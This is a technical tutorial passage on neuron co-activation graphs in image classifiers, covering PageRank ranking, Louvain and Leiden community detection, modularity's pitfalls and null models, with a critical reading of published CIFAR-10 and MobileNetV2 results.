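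We can see this by adding a seventh neuron to the example, with a single edge of weight 0.6 to neuron 1. Neurons 1, 3 and 4 now all have a weighted degree of 1.8, but neuron 1 has a PageRank of 0.190 and the other two have 0.179. Neuron 1 ranks higher because the only edge a walker can take from neuron 7 leads to it. It is doubtful that this makes neuron 1 more important to the network, since it only shows that a peripheral neuron correlates with neuron 1 and no other neuron.

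Henning and colleagues also prove that in an unweighted graph, a node's PageRank, scaled so that the average is 1, never exceeds its number of edges. A neuron with two edges can therefore score at most twice the average, whatever its neighbors are. Horta and colleagues point out that a node with a low degree may still have a high PageRank, but this bound tightly limits how high it can be for neurons with very few edges.

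Communities make a bigger difference. Avrachenkov and colleagues find that in a graph with communities, an extra term appears that depends on how the nodes are divided among them. This term vanishes for two communities of equal size if the jumps are uniform. In the extreme case, a group has no edges to the rest of the graph, and the walker enters and leaves it only by jumping. A group like this with a tenth of the neurons gets exactly a tenth of the total PageRank, however strong its internal correlations are, whereas it could fill the top of a ranking by weighted degree. PageRank therefore partly corrects for density when a dense group has few links to the outside.

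A researcher can easily check what PageRank adds in a given case by computing the rank correlation between the PageRank and weighted-degree rankings and looking up the neurons whose ranks differ most. If the correlation is 0.99, weighted degree would have worked as well and is easier to explain.

PageRank has a clearer advantage over weighted degree when the question concerns one class, because the walker's jumps can favor particular neurons. If every jump goes to neuron 1, the scores of neurons 1 to 6 are 0.31, 0.20, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06. Neuron 4, which tied for first place when the jumps were uniform, falls to fourth. Gleich calls this the localized use of PageRank. If every jump went to the "ship" output neuron, PageRank would rank the hidden neurons by how closely they connect to "ship", directly or through other neurons. Weighted degree can't do this.

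### The start values and tolerance printed in 2021

Horta and colleagues print the formula above with (1 − d)/N as its first term. They start every neuron at 1 and stop when an update changes every score by less than a tolerance of 0.001. In their graph of 4,012 neurons, the correct scores add up to 1, so the mean score is only about 0.00025, or about a quarter of the tolerance.

The following calculation applies to the printed equations, not necessarily to the code that the team ran. The start values add up to 4,012 instead of 1. If d is 0.85, each update turns a total T into 0.15 + 0.85 × T, which multiplies the surplus by 0.85. If all neurons also have the same weighted degree, the change in each score falls below 0.001 at the 32nd update. Each score then still contains about 0.0055 of its start value, which is 22 times the correct score of 0.00025, and all scores add up to about 23.

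Unequal degrees reduce the effect, because the scores of the best-connected neurons change more per update and delay the stop. If one neuron has five times the average weighted degree, the calculation runs for about 42 updates, and the surplus is still more than four times the correct total. By then the surplus has moved around the graph like the walker without jumps, so each neuron's share of it is roughly proportional to its weighted degree. Stopping too early therefore makes PageRank look even more like weighted degree than it is. A small test would not expose the problem, because the six-neuron scores add up to 1.02 with the same settings.

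The code probably used another common version of the formula, also used by Henning and colleagues, in which the first term is 1 − d and the scores average 1. In that version, start values of 1 already have the correct total, and a tolerance of 0.001 is a thousandth of the mean score. If the code did use it, the settings were reasonable and only the printed equation doesn't match them. Horta and colleagues also got clearly different results when they removed neurons in PageRank order than when they removed them in degree order, which would be surprising if leftover start values had dominated the scores.

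Gross and Spieker give the same formula and start values but no tolerance. Starting each neuron's score at 1/N avoids the difficulty. Adding up the final scores is a quick check, since a total far from 1 means the calculation stopped too soon or the graph has neurons without edges.

### What distorts a ranking

Even a fully converged ranking depends on features of the graph that have little to do with a neuron's importance, such as the width of its layer. For example, consider a graph with one layer of 1,000 neurons and one of 50, where any two neurons have an edge with a probability of 10% if they share a layer and 2% if they don't, and all edges have equal weight. A neuron has about 101 edges on average in the wide layer and about 25 in the narrow one. Neurons in the wide layer get PageRank scores about 2.7 times as high, although no neuron in the example has a special role. Comparing each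 neuron with its layer's average removes most of this effect, but it also prevents comparisons between layers.

Near-duplicate neurons raise one another's scores in the same way. If we add an exact copy of neuron 1 to the original six, the copy has a correlation of 1 with neuron 1 and the same edges as neuron 1 to neurons 2 and 3.

| Neuron | Weighted degree before | PageRank before | Weighted degree after | PageRank after |
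|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.146 | 2.2 | 0.156 |
| Copy of 1 | – | – | 2.2 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.208 | 2.4 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.208 | 1.8 | 0.155 |

Neuron 1 now ranks above neuron 4, narrowly by PageRank and by a wide margin by weighted degree. But the copy adds no new information, and if anything it makes neuron 1 easier to do without. A high rank can therefore be a sign that a neuron is redundant rather than essential. One remedy is to merge neurons whose correlation exceeds, say, 0.95 before ranking, and to report the size of each merged block.

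Changing the threshold can also reverse the order of two neurons. Suppose one neuron has ten edges of 0.31 and another has five edges of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.3, the first has the higher weighted degree, 3.1 compared with 3.0. With a threshold of 0.32, the first has no edges left and gets the lowest possible PageRank. Neurons with many moderate correlations are the most vulnerable to this, so a ranking should be reported for the same range of thresholds as any other result from the graph.

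### Scores for input features and output classes

Horta and colleagues include the output neurons in their graph, and Gross and Spieker rank the input features of their policy along with its neurons. PageRank scores all of these nodes on the same scale, but how to interpret a score depends on whether the node is an input feature, a hidden neuron or an output neuron.

The score of an output neuron such as "ship" depends on how many hidden neurons have activations that rise and fall with its own over the chosen pictures. It doesn't measure how well the network recognizes ships, and it can change with the share of ships among the pictures. Output neurons aren't suitable candidates for removal, because removing one deletes a class.

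The scores of input features need more careful interpretation. The edge between two features depends only on the data, not on the network, so a feature can score high because it correlates with other features, even if the network ignores it. Conversely, a sensor that gives the same reading on every recorded input gets no edges and therefore a low score, although a change in that reading might strongly affect the network's output.

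### Checking stability by resampling

PageRank always gives the same scores for the same graph, but the graph depends on a sample of inputs, so a ranking can look more certain than it is. In the six-neuron example, neuron 1 trails neuron 3 by 0.6 in weighted degree. If a small sample raises two of neuron 1's weak correlations above the threshold of 0.3 and nothing else changes, neuron 1 overtakes neuron 3.

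Resampling the inputs can measure this uncertainty. Each sample has as many inputs as the original set, drawn with replacement, so some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. Rebuilding the graph with the same threshold and ranking the neurons again for each of a few hundred samples gives a range of ranks for each neuron. A neuron that stays between 1st and 10th place is reliably near the top, unlike one that moves between 5th and 900th. If the inputs come from journeys or videos, each sample should draw whole journeys or videos instead of individual inputs.

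A simpler check for a list of top neurons is to split the inputs into two random halves, rank the neurons on each half, and count how many appear in both top 50 lists. Two random lists of 50 from 4,012 neurons would share 0.6 neurons on average, so even 20 shared neurons would be far more than expected by chance. But the other 30 places in each list would still depend on which pictures were in the sample. Neither check detects the effects of wide layers or duplicate neurons, since these recur in every sample.

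Resampling matters most when comparing rankings between two labels. Gross and Spieker report different top 50 neurons for two safety properties, one with 12 recorded states and the other with 206. Interpreting this difference requires knowing how much the list changes between samples for a single label. A fair comparison would draw many sets of 12 states from the 206 and measure how much their top 50 lists differ. For the smaller set, there is no good substitute for more data, because drawing 12 states from it with replacement gives fewer than eight distinct states on average.

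## Finding groups of neurons with the Louvain algorithm

PageRank scores each neuron individually. Finding groups of neurons means dividing up the whole graph, which requires a measure of how good a division is. Horta and colleagues used modularity as this measure and searched for the division with the highest modularity using the Louvain algorithm.

### Modularity

Modularity, or Q, is the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share expected if someone placed the edges at random but kept every neuron's weighted degree. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over communities. With edge weights in place of their link counts, it is

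Q = Σ [ w(c)/W − (D(c)/2W)² ]

Here W is the total weight of all edges in the graph, w(c) is the total weight of the edges inside community c, and D(c) is the sum of the weighted degrees of its neurons. Each edge's weight counts toward the degrees of both its ends, so the degrees of all neurons add up to 2W. A randomly placed end lands in community c with probability D(c)/2W, and both ends of an edge land there with probability (D(c)/2W)².

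The six-neuron graph has seven edges of 0.6, so W is 4.2. Each group of three has an internal weight of 1.8 and a total degree of 4.2. It therefore contributes 1.8/4.2 − (4.2/8.4)², or 3/7 − 1/4, and the two groups together give Q = 6/7 − 1/2, about 0.36. Other divisions of the same graph score lower:

| Division | Share inside | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
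| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| Each neuron alone | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

The score depends on the threshold too. With all 15 edges in place, the division into two groups of three scores only 0.12.

The expected weight between two neurons is the product of their weighted degrees divided by 2W, so an edge of a given weight counts for less when it connects neurons with high weighted degrees. The edge between neurons 3 and 4 and the edge between neurons 1 and 2 both have a weight of 0.6, but their expected weights are 0.39 and 0.17. In *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) look back on their method after 15 years and note that modularity therefore tends to put high-degree nodes in different communities. In a co-activation graph, the top-ranked neurons will then often be spread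 over several groups.

### A run of Louvain by hand

Six neurons can be divided into groups in 203 ways, so a computer can try them all. Twenty neurons can be divided in about 52 trillion ways, and no known method finds the best division of a large graph in a reasonable time. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain algorithm, which quickly finds a good division that may not be the best.

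It starts with each neuron in a community of its own and visits the neurons one after another. At each visit it takes the neuron out of its community and calculates how much Q would rise if the neuron joined the community of each of its neighbors. It then makes the best move, or puts the neuron back if no move is better. The gain from adding a lone neuron i to community c is

ΔQ = w(i,c)/W − D(i) × D(c)/(2W²)

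where w(i,c) is the total weight of the edges between i and the members of c. If neuron 1 joins neuron 2, for example, the gain is 0.6/4.2 − (1.2 × 1.2)/(2 × 4.2²) = 0.143 − 0.041 = 0.102. Joining neuron 3 would add only 0.082, because neuron 3 has a higher degree. Visiting the neurons in numerical order leads to five moves:

| Neuron visited | Move | Gain | Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | joins 2 | 0.102 | −0.071 |
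| 3 | joins 1 and 2 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| 4 | joins 5 | 0.082 | 0.173 |
| 5 | leaves 4 and joins 6 | 0.020 | 0.194 |
| 4, in the second round | joins 5 and 6 | 0.163 | 0.357 |

A third round changes nothing, so the first phase ends. In the second phase, the algorithm turns each community into a single node. The new graph has two nodes joined by an edge of 0.6, and each node has a loop of 1.8 for the edges inside its old community. Louvain then runs the first phase on this smaller graph. Merging the two nodes would change Q by 0.143 − 0.5 = −0.357, so the algorithm stops and returns the two groups of three. In a larger graph, the two phases would alternate several times, merging communities into bigger ones.

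The gain formula printed in the original paper has only half of the first term, so code that follows it will compute the wrong gains. For the first move above, the formula gives 0.031, but Q rises by 0.102. The documentation of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, prints the same halved term, but its code uses the correct one. Halving the first term is equivalent to doubling the second, which favors smaller communities.

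### Why runs differ

A neuron can only join communities that exist when its turn comes, so the order of the visits can affect the result. The six-neuron graph gives the same two groups in any order. But if we add a seventh neuron with edges of 0.6 to neurons 3 and 4 only, two divisions tie for the highest modularity, at 0.27. Neuron 7 is in the left group in one division and in the right group in the other. A run returns one of them, depending on the order and on how the program breaks ties, and the output does not indicate that the other exists.

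In their 2008 tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes had little influence on the final modularity. But the order can still change the groups, since two quite different divisions can have nearly the same modularity. Most programs shuffle the nodes, so the groups can vary between runs. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it hides this variation.

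A better approach is to run the algorithm perhaps 100 times with different seeds, keep the division with the highest Q, and record for every pair of neurons the share of runs that put them in the same community. Pairs with a share near 1 are stable, while a neuron like number 7 would stand out because its partners change from run to run. Horta and colleagues ran Louvain ten times on their CIFAR-10 graph and got the same communities each time. This makes it unlikely that another division is common, but one that appears in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. To find out how much the groups depend on the sample of pictures, a researcher has to resample the inputs, as with PageRank.

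### What the Leiden algorithm repairs

Louvain can produce communities whose parts are not connected to each other, and repeating the algorithm does not fix this. It moves nodes one at a time, and the node it moves may be the only connection between two parts of a community. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, give an example with seven nodes. Node 0 connects nodes 1, 2 and 3 to nodes 4, 5 and 6, and it also has many edges to the rest of the graph. Once enough of its outside neighbors have formed a community, moving node 0 there raises Q. The six remaining nodes are then in the same community but form two unconnected pieces. Splitting them would raise Q further, but moving any single node would not, so Louvain leaves them together. The next merging phase turns them into one node, and the algorithm can no longer separate them.

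Traag and colleagues measured how often this happens in six large networks, including networks of co-authors, products and web pages. After a single run of Louvain, usually about 1% of the communities were disconnected. Running the algorithm again from its own result raised modularity but made the problem worse. In the co-author network, the disconnected share reached 16%. Up to 25% of communities were badly connected, meaning a further search could split them and raise modularity.

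Their remedy, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step before the merging phase. Within each community, it starts again with every node alone and merges only nodes that are well connected to the community. The resulting pieces become the nodes of the smaller graph. Pieces from the same community start the next round together, but the algorithm can still separate them. Traag and colleagues prove that every community is connected after each run, and that repeated runs approach a division in which no subset of a community could move elsewhere and raise Q. Repeated runs matter because, in their tests, Leiden produced more badly connected communities than Louvain after one run.

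The two networks with the worst figures have only six or seven edges per node, while the MobileNetV2 graph has about 92 per neuron, so disconnected communities may be rarer in co-activation graphs. Leiden is still the safer default because researchers tend to assume that neurons in one community share a function, and that assumption makes little sense when the community consists of two pieces with no edge between them.

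### Resolution runs in two directions

Modularity has a built-in preference for communities of a certain size. To adjust it, many programs multiply the expected share by a resolution parameter γ:

Q(γ) = Σ [ w(c)/W − γ × (D(c)/2W)² ]

A higher γ penalizes large communities more, so the graph splits into more and smaller ones. In the six-neuron graph, the two groups of three score highest for any γ between 0.29 and 2.33. Below that range, a single group of six scores highest, and above it the groups of three break up. As with the threshold, the result is more convincing because it holds across a wide range.

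Some programs use "resolution" to mean something other than γ. In NetworkX, a value above 1 favors smaller communities, and the documentation of igraph's *cluster_louvain* likewise states that lower values typically give fewer, larger clusters. By contrast, a higher value in Gephi, a program for drawing graphs, gives fewer, larger communities, according to Public Data Lab's guide *co hashtag network*. CorText's *Distribution of a WOS corpus in clusters* describes the same behavior as in Gephi for a text-analysis platform.

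The second convention comes from judging communities by how long a random walker stays inside them. python-louvain's *Community detection for NetworkX Documentation* defines resolution as the time the walker has. A walker with more time gets further, so communities have to be larger to hold it. In the simplest version, the time multiplies the first term of the formula instead of the second, so a time of 1.2 corresponds to a γ of 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

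In 2021, Horta and colleagues raised the resolution from 1.0 to 1.2 to get fewer communities, which fits the convention in Gephi, the program they used to draw their graphs. In NetworkX, a resolution of 1.2 would push the graph toward more communities, so someone reproducing their result there would need to try about 0.83 instead. The six-neuron graph can be used to check which convention a program follows. At a resolution of 0.2, NetworkX's convention puts all six neurons in one group, while the opposite convention puts each neuron in its own group.

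### The resolution limit

At the default setting, modularity can miss small groups, even clear ones. Merging two communities raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds the expected weight, which is the product of their total degrees divided by 2W. As the rest of the graph grows, W grows and the expected weight shrinks, so eventually a single edge between two small groups is enough for merging them to raise Q.

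The two groups of three show how soon this can happen. Suppose they are part of a larger graph but have no edges to the rest of it. Each group has a total degree of 4.2, and an edge of 0.6 connects the two groups. Merging them raises Q once W exceeds 14.7, which takes only 18 additional edges of 0.6 elsewhere in the graph. The best division then puts all six neurons in one community, even though their own edges have not changed.

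Fortunato and Barthélemy derive a general limit on the groups that maximizing modularity can separate in graphs with equal edge weights. If two groups of the same size have one edge to each other and one each to the rest of the graph, maximizing modularity merges them when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the number of edges in the whole graph. For example, in a ring of 30 groups of five nodes, with every pair inside a group connected and single edges between neighboring groups, keeping the groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but joining neighboring groups in pairs gives 0.888. Groups with more edges to each other can be merged even when they are much larger, in the extreme case with up to L/4 internal edges each.

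The MobileNetV2 graph has 184,144 edges, so √(L/2) is 303. If we ignore differences in weight, maximizing modularity could merge two groups of 25 neurons even if every neuron correlated with all others in its group and only one edge joined the groups. Researchers looking for small groups of neurons with a specific job probably care about groups of this size.

In 2008, Blondel and colleagues wrote that Louvain seemed to get around the limit, because its first pass found all 30 groups in the ring and only the second pass joined them in pairs. By 2023, Blondel and colleagues wrote that Louvain inherits the limit from modularity. The intermediate divisions remain useful, as does Fortunato and Barthélemy's advice to search for further groups inside each community.

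Raising γ helps only when all groups are of similar size. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that raising γ eventually splits large groups, possibly before it separates the small ones. In the paper's test networks with groups of very different sizes, no value of γ recovered the true groups, although other methods found them easily. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) reports that real graphs usually have groups of very different sizes.

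### Groups in small image classifiers

The first groupings came from classifiers for clothing and handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 followed in 2021. In each case, Horta and colleagues looked at which output neurons fell into the same community at the default resolution:

| Pictures | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | deer, dog, horse | frog, bird, cat | airplane, ship, truck, automobile |
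| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt/top, pullover, coat, shirt | trouser, dress | sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot |
| Handwritten digits | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 3 |

The CIFAR-10 result is hard to attribute to chance. Randomly sorting the ten classes into groups of three, three and four would have a 1 in 210 chance of putting the four vehicles together. An untrained copy of the network also mixed animals and vehicles. At a resolution of 1.2, the two animal groups merged, leaving one group of animals and one of vehicles. A similar change in resolution joined trousers and dresses to the other clothes. Horta and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of meaning within the network.

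Visual similarity could also explain much of the grouping. Vehicles have straight edges and often stand against sky, water or road, and a network that relied on such features would produce the same groups without anything like a concept of a vehicle. The finer division also fits meaning less well, since most people would group cats with dogs before grouping them with frogs. Louvain grouped bags with shoes, although a drawing of the graph placed them close to the clothes. Horta and colleagues suggest that "bag" lies between the two groups, which Louvain can't represent because it assigns every node to exactly one community.

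For the digits, Horta found no clear meaning in the groups, despite a modularity above 0.4. The first group contains four of the five even digits, but this may be a coincidence. A random division into groups of four, four and two would put four even or four odd digits together about 8% of the time, and a digit's shape has nothing to do with whether it is even.

Both CIFAR-10 divisions have the same printed modularity, 0.489. Two groups can't have a modularity above 0.5, because at least half of the edge weight is expected to lie inside them by chance. If animals and vehicles were the only two communities, a modularity of 0.489 would require at least 98.9% of the edge weight to lie inside them. This is possible because the threshold removes the negative correlations between neurons that respond more to animals and neurons that respond more to vehicles. The two Fashion-MNIST groups at the higher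 resolution have a similar modularity of 0.474. But for the three-group CIFAR-10 division to reach 0.489 too, merging the animal groups would have to leave modularity almost exactly unchanged. A simpler explanation would be that the number was copied from one table to the other.

### Extracting a taxonomy of classes

Two levels of resolution give a very coarse hierarchy. *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction* (Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2023) replaced Louvain with a method that builds a whole tree of classes. It used networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labeled photographs.

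They built a co-activation graph with the usual threshold of 0.3. They then used two standard methods, Node2Vec and FastRP, to turn each node into a vector, or list of numbers, so that nodes with similar positions in the graph got similar vectors. A clustering program repeatedly merged the two closest clusters until only one remained, and the order of the mergers formed a tree.

To name the clusters, the team took categories such as "dog" or "mammal" from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They scored how well a cluster C matches a category t by

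F(C,t) = 2 × N(C,t) / (N(C) + N(t))

where N(C,t) is the number of classes in both, and N(C) and N(t) are the sizes of the cluster and the category. For example, a cluster of five of the six CIFAR-10 animals and one vehicle would score 10/12, or 0.83, for "animal", while a cluster of all ten classes would score 12/16, or 0.75. The team chose the assignment of names with the best total score and deleted clusters that got no name.

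Their final measure, semantic adequacy, compares the links of the extracted tree with those of WordNet. It is twice the number of shared links divided by the number of links in both trees together, so 1 is a perfect match. The direct version counts only links between a category and the one immediately above it. The transitive version counts all higher categories. Placing "German shepherd" directly under "dog" is an error in the direct version, because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between, but it is correct in the transitive one. With Node2Vec, the best scores were:

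| Network | CIFAR-100, direct | CIFAR-100, transitive | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VGG-16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchy-aware ResNet | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

VGG-16 and ResNet are two image network designs. The ResNets had 18 layers for CIFAR-100 and 152 for ImageNet. The hierarchy-aware versions had extra branches that learned broader categories during training, so it is unsurprising that their trees match a human hierarchy best. The plain networks are more interesting because they learned only the individual classes and still scored well above the untrained one. The baseline for a direct score of 0.50 is therefore not zero but the untrained score of 0.22 or 0.24.

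These are the best results from many combinations of clustering settings, so a researcher without WordNet to compare against might pick a worse tree. Horta and colleagues also ran statistical tests comparing the designs across these settings, and on the transitive measure the hierarchy-aware ResNets were significantly better than the plain ones on both datasets. But results from different settings applied to one network aren't independent evidence about its design. Independent evidence would require several networks of each design, each trained from a new random start.

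### The hidden neurons in each group

These findings all describe which groups the output classes fall into. In the CIFAR-10 graph, ten of the 4,012 nodes are output classes. The other 4,002 determine nearly all of the modularity, but the published groupings don't list which layers they come from or what they respond to. Horta and colleagues think it plausible that filters for animal parts belong to the animal communities and filters for vehicle parts to the vehicle community, but they leave this claim for future work.

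Two classes can also be in the same community without using the same hidden neurons. When the resolution limit merges the two groups of three, neurons 1 and 6 end up in one community, although neuron 1 has edges only to neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 6 only to neurons 4 and 5. If neurons 1 and 6 were the output neurons for "dog" and "horse", a table of communities would list them together even though they would share no neighbors.

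## Judging whether a modularity score means anything

Horta interprets the modularity of the digit and clothing graphs, above 0.4 in both cases, as a sign that their communities are denser regions of the graph. These scores do not establish that the communities are functional modules, because a graph without any groups can also score above 0.4, and neurons in a real group do not necessarily perform a function together. Null models help with the first problem, but only experiments on the network can determine whether the neurons in a group share a function.

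### Graphs without groups can score highly

The expected share in the modularity formula is an average over random graphs for one fixed division. Louvain instead searches for the division with the highest modularity, so it finds groups even in a random graph. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, give the example of a random graph with 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, which makes about 400 edges. Sorting the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many ways to sort 200 nodes that one of them typically puts about 36 edges inside each group. Then 252 of the 400 edges lie inside groups, a share of 0.63. Subtracting the expected share of 0.14 gives a Q of 0.49.

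The trained MobileNetV2 scored 0.489. This doesn't make that result worthless, because the baseline falls as a graph gets denser. Guimerà and colleagues offer an approximate formula for the best modularity of a random graph with N nodes and an average of k edges per node:

Q(random) ≈ (1 − 2/√N) × (2/k)^(2/3)

The formula gives 0.54 for the graph of 200 nodes, so it is only a rough guide. For 4,012 nodes with 92 edges each, it gives 0.08, and the score of 0.489 is about six times as high. The formula assumes that all nodes have similar degrees. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* finds that with uneven degrees, the baseline scales with the average of the square root of the degree, divided by the average degree. That ratio is at most 0.10 for the MobileNetV2 graph, which also suggests a low baseline.

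A higher modularity score than a random graph's still doesn't prove that there are separate groups. Suppose 100 filters respond to edges at 100 slightly different angles, and each correlates only with the five filters nearest in angle on either side. The graph is a ring with 500 connections. Cutting it into five arcs of 20 filters breaks 15 connections at each cut and leaves 425 inside the arcs, so Q is 0.85 − 0.20, or 0.65. This is far above the random baseline and above any score for the published image classifiers, even though there is no angle at which one group ends and another begins.

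### Threshold, density and comparisons between graphs

In the six-neuron example, the two groups of three have a modularity of 0.36 at a threshold of 0.3 but only 0.12 with all 15 edges kept, although the activations are identical. The eight weak edges all run between the groups, so keeping them lowers the share of edge weight inside the groups from 0.86 to 0.62.

A higher threshold also raises the score that a graph gets by chance. These are the baselines from the formula for 4,012 neurons:

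| Average edges per neuron | Share of pairs kept | Q of a random graph |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.5% | 0.03 |
| 92 | 2.3% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.33 |

The score also depends on the number of groups. A division into k equal groups can't score above 1 − 1/k, which is 0.67 for three groups and 0.9 for ten. A network trained on 100 classes could therefore score higher than one trained on ten just because it has more groups. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, advise against comparing raw scores across networks for this reason. They note that a web graph of 118 million pages, with a modularity of at least 0.984, may not be especially modular, since scores tend towards 1 in large graphs with many small groups.

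Two raw modularity scores are comparable if the graphs have the same neurons and the same number of edges, come from the same number of inputs, and went through the same search at the same resolution. If any of these differs, each score needs its own null model.

Even in a fair comparison, the difference in modularity (Q) between two graphs may be due to chance. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, use a permutation test to compare brain networks of two groups of people, and the same method applies directly to co-activation graphs. One pools the inputs used to build both graphs, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, rebuilds both graphs and records the difference in Q. After a thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of random differences at least as large as the real one.

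### The untrained network

The most useful control in this literature is a graph that Horta and colleagues built from a MobileNetV2 with random weights. Its modularity was 0.22, less than half the 0.489 of the trained network's graph. The random network's communities were airplane, cat, dog and ship; automobile and bird; and deer, frog, horse and truck.

The gap in modularity is good evidence that training changed how the neurons correlate, because the architecture was the same and the pictures came from the same dataset. It also shows that the procedure doesn't automatically sort classes by meaning. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to training, because the comparison used only one untrained network and so doesn't show how much the score varies from one random start to another. The gap of 0.27 would be more than 13 standard deviations if the standard deviation were 0.02, but less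 than two if it were 0.15.

Density is another possible explanation. The thesis gives the number of edges only for the trained network. A random graph of this size with about 18 edges per neuron would score 0.22, so if the untrained graph were that sparse, its score would be no better than chance. If it had 92 edges per neuron, the pictures and the architecture would already produce considerable grouping before training.

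The mixing of animals and vehicles is weaker evidence than it seems, because nothing connects the output neuron labeled "dog" with dogs before training. Swapping the labels "dog" and "truck" would change nothing in the network, so the output classes were bound to fall into arbitrary groups. A random division into groups of four, two and four would mix animals and vehicles in all three about 46% of the time. The control therefore can't rule out that similar backgrounds and colors would be enough to put the vehicles together. A better test would train only the output layer and leave the hidden layers random, so that the output neurons correspond to their classes but the features remain unlearned.

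Mostafa and Mondal used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels as another control. They saved 20 graphs per layer during training and correlated each graph's modularity with the network's accuracy. With the standard modularity formula, the second-layer correlation for handwritten digits was 0.23 with the true labels and 0.46 with shuffled ones, though one would hope for a higher correlation with the true labels. For clothing, it was 0.62 with the true labels and 0.14 with shuffled ones. Formulas that allow overlapping communities gave stronger correlations for the true labels, at least 0.77 in the second layer for both datasets.

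These results only weakly support a link between modularity and learning. The graphs came from successive moments of one training run, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The shuffled-label networks also learned almost nothing, ending at 11% to 12% accuracy on their training images, so there was little real change in accuracy to correlate with modularity.

### Which null model answers which question

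A common null model keeps every node's degree and rewires the edges at random. Rewiring destroys the triangles that appear even in correlations of random data, so a correlation graph can score higher than this null model even when the data is random. Hosseini and Kesler credit Andrew Zalesky and colleagues with a null model that instead generates random covariance tables whose entries have the same overall distribution as those in the real table.

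Correlations constrain one another, so a large table filled with random numbers almost never matches any possible data. Masuda and colleagues therefore recommend null models that always produce valid correlation tables.

The choice of null model can change a conclusion. Hosseini and Kesler compared 28 young survivors of leukemia with 31 healthy controls, using correlations between the volumes of 90 brain regions. As null models, they tried rewired graphs, Zalesky's random tables and correlations of shuffled data. At higher densities, even the direction of the difference between the groups depended on the null model. They measured clustering and path lengths, not modularity, but the triangles that determine clustering also affect modularity.

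For a co-activation graph, the main options are:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each neuron's activations across all inputs | Each neuron's set of activations | Do the groups go beyond sampling noise? |
| Shuffle them within each class | Also each neuron's class averages | Do the groups reflect more than shared class preferences? |
| Rewire the edges | Each neuron's degree | Are the edges more clustered than the degrees imply? |
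| Random-matrix null | The expected noise and, optionally, a pattern common to all neurons | Which groups remain once these are subtracted? |
| Untrained weights | Architecture and pictures | Did training produce the groups? |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, pictures and training procedure | Did the correct labels matter? |

Shuffling across all inputs is easy, but with enough inputs it is a weak test. With 10,000 pictures, a shuffled graph has almost no edges above 0.3, so it has to be given the same number of edges as the real graph instead of the same threshold. Nearly any network will then score higher than its shuffled versions. Shuffling within classes is a stricter test. It preserves the average correlation of 0.8 between neurons J and K of the earlier example, which both prefer ships but are otherwise unrelated. If the real graph scores no higher than graphs shuffled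 this way, the groups may just be lists of neurons that prefer the same classes.

The random-matrix null changes the modularity formula. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, show that for a full correlation table, the usual expected value for two units is the product of each one's correlation with the sum of all activity. A large group makes up most of that sum. Suppose eight neurons correlate perfectly with one another, and two more correlate perfectly with each other but not with the eight. The expected correlation is 0.94 inside the large group and 0.06 inside the small one. The actual correlation is 1 in both, so the large group barely exceeds its expected value. Thresholding changes the numbers but doesn't remove the source of the bias, because Louvain still multiplies degrees.

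Their replacement uses eigenvalues, which measure how much of the total variance follows each of several independent patterns of activity. For N unrelated neurons and T inputs, noise alone produces eigenvalues up to about

(1 + √(N/T))²

Only patterns above this limit count as structure. The full table of the six-neuron example has two eigenvalues above 1. The larger is 2.95, and in its pattern all six neurons rise and fall together. The other is 1.49, and in its pattern neurons 1 to 3 rise when 4 to 6 fall. With 1,000 inputs the noise limit is 1.16, so both patterns count. With 20 inputs it is 2.40, and the pattern that separates the two groups is lost in the noise. (The formula is meant for large N, so these figures are only an illustration. For 4,012 neurons and 10,000 pictures the limit is 2.67.)

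MacMahon and Garlaschelli also subtract the pattern common to all units when there is one. For the prices of 445 American stocks over 2,500 days, the largest eigenvalue was about 175, or 39% of the total variance, because most stocks follow the market. Unless this common pattern is subtracted, the best division puts all the stocks in one group. In an image network, overall brightness or contrast might play the same role. The method needs more inputs than neurons, and for small groups MacMahon and Garlaschelli prefer to estimate the noise limit by shuffling. Shuffling also seems wise for neurons that are silent most of the time, because their activations are far from meeting the formula's assumptions.

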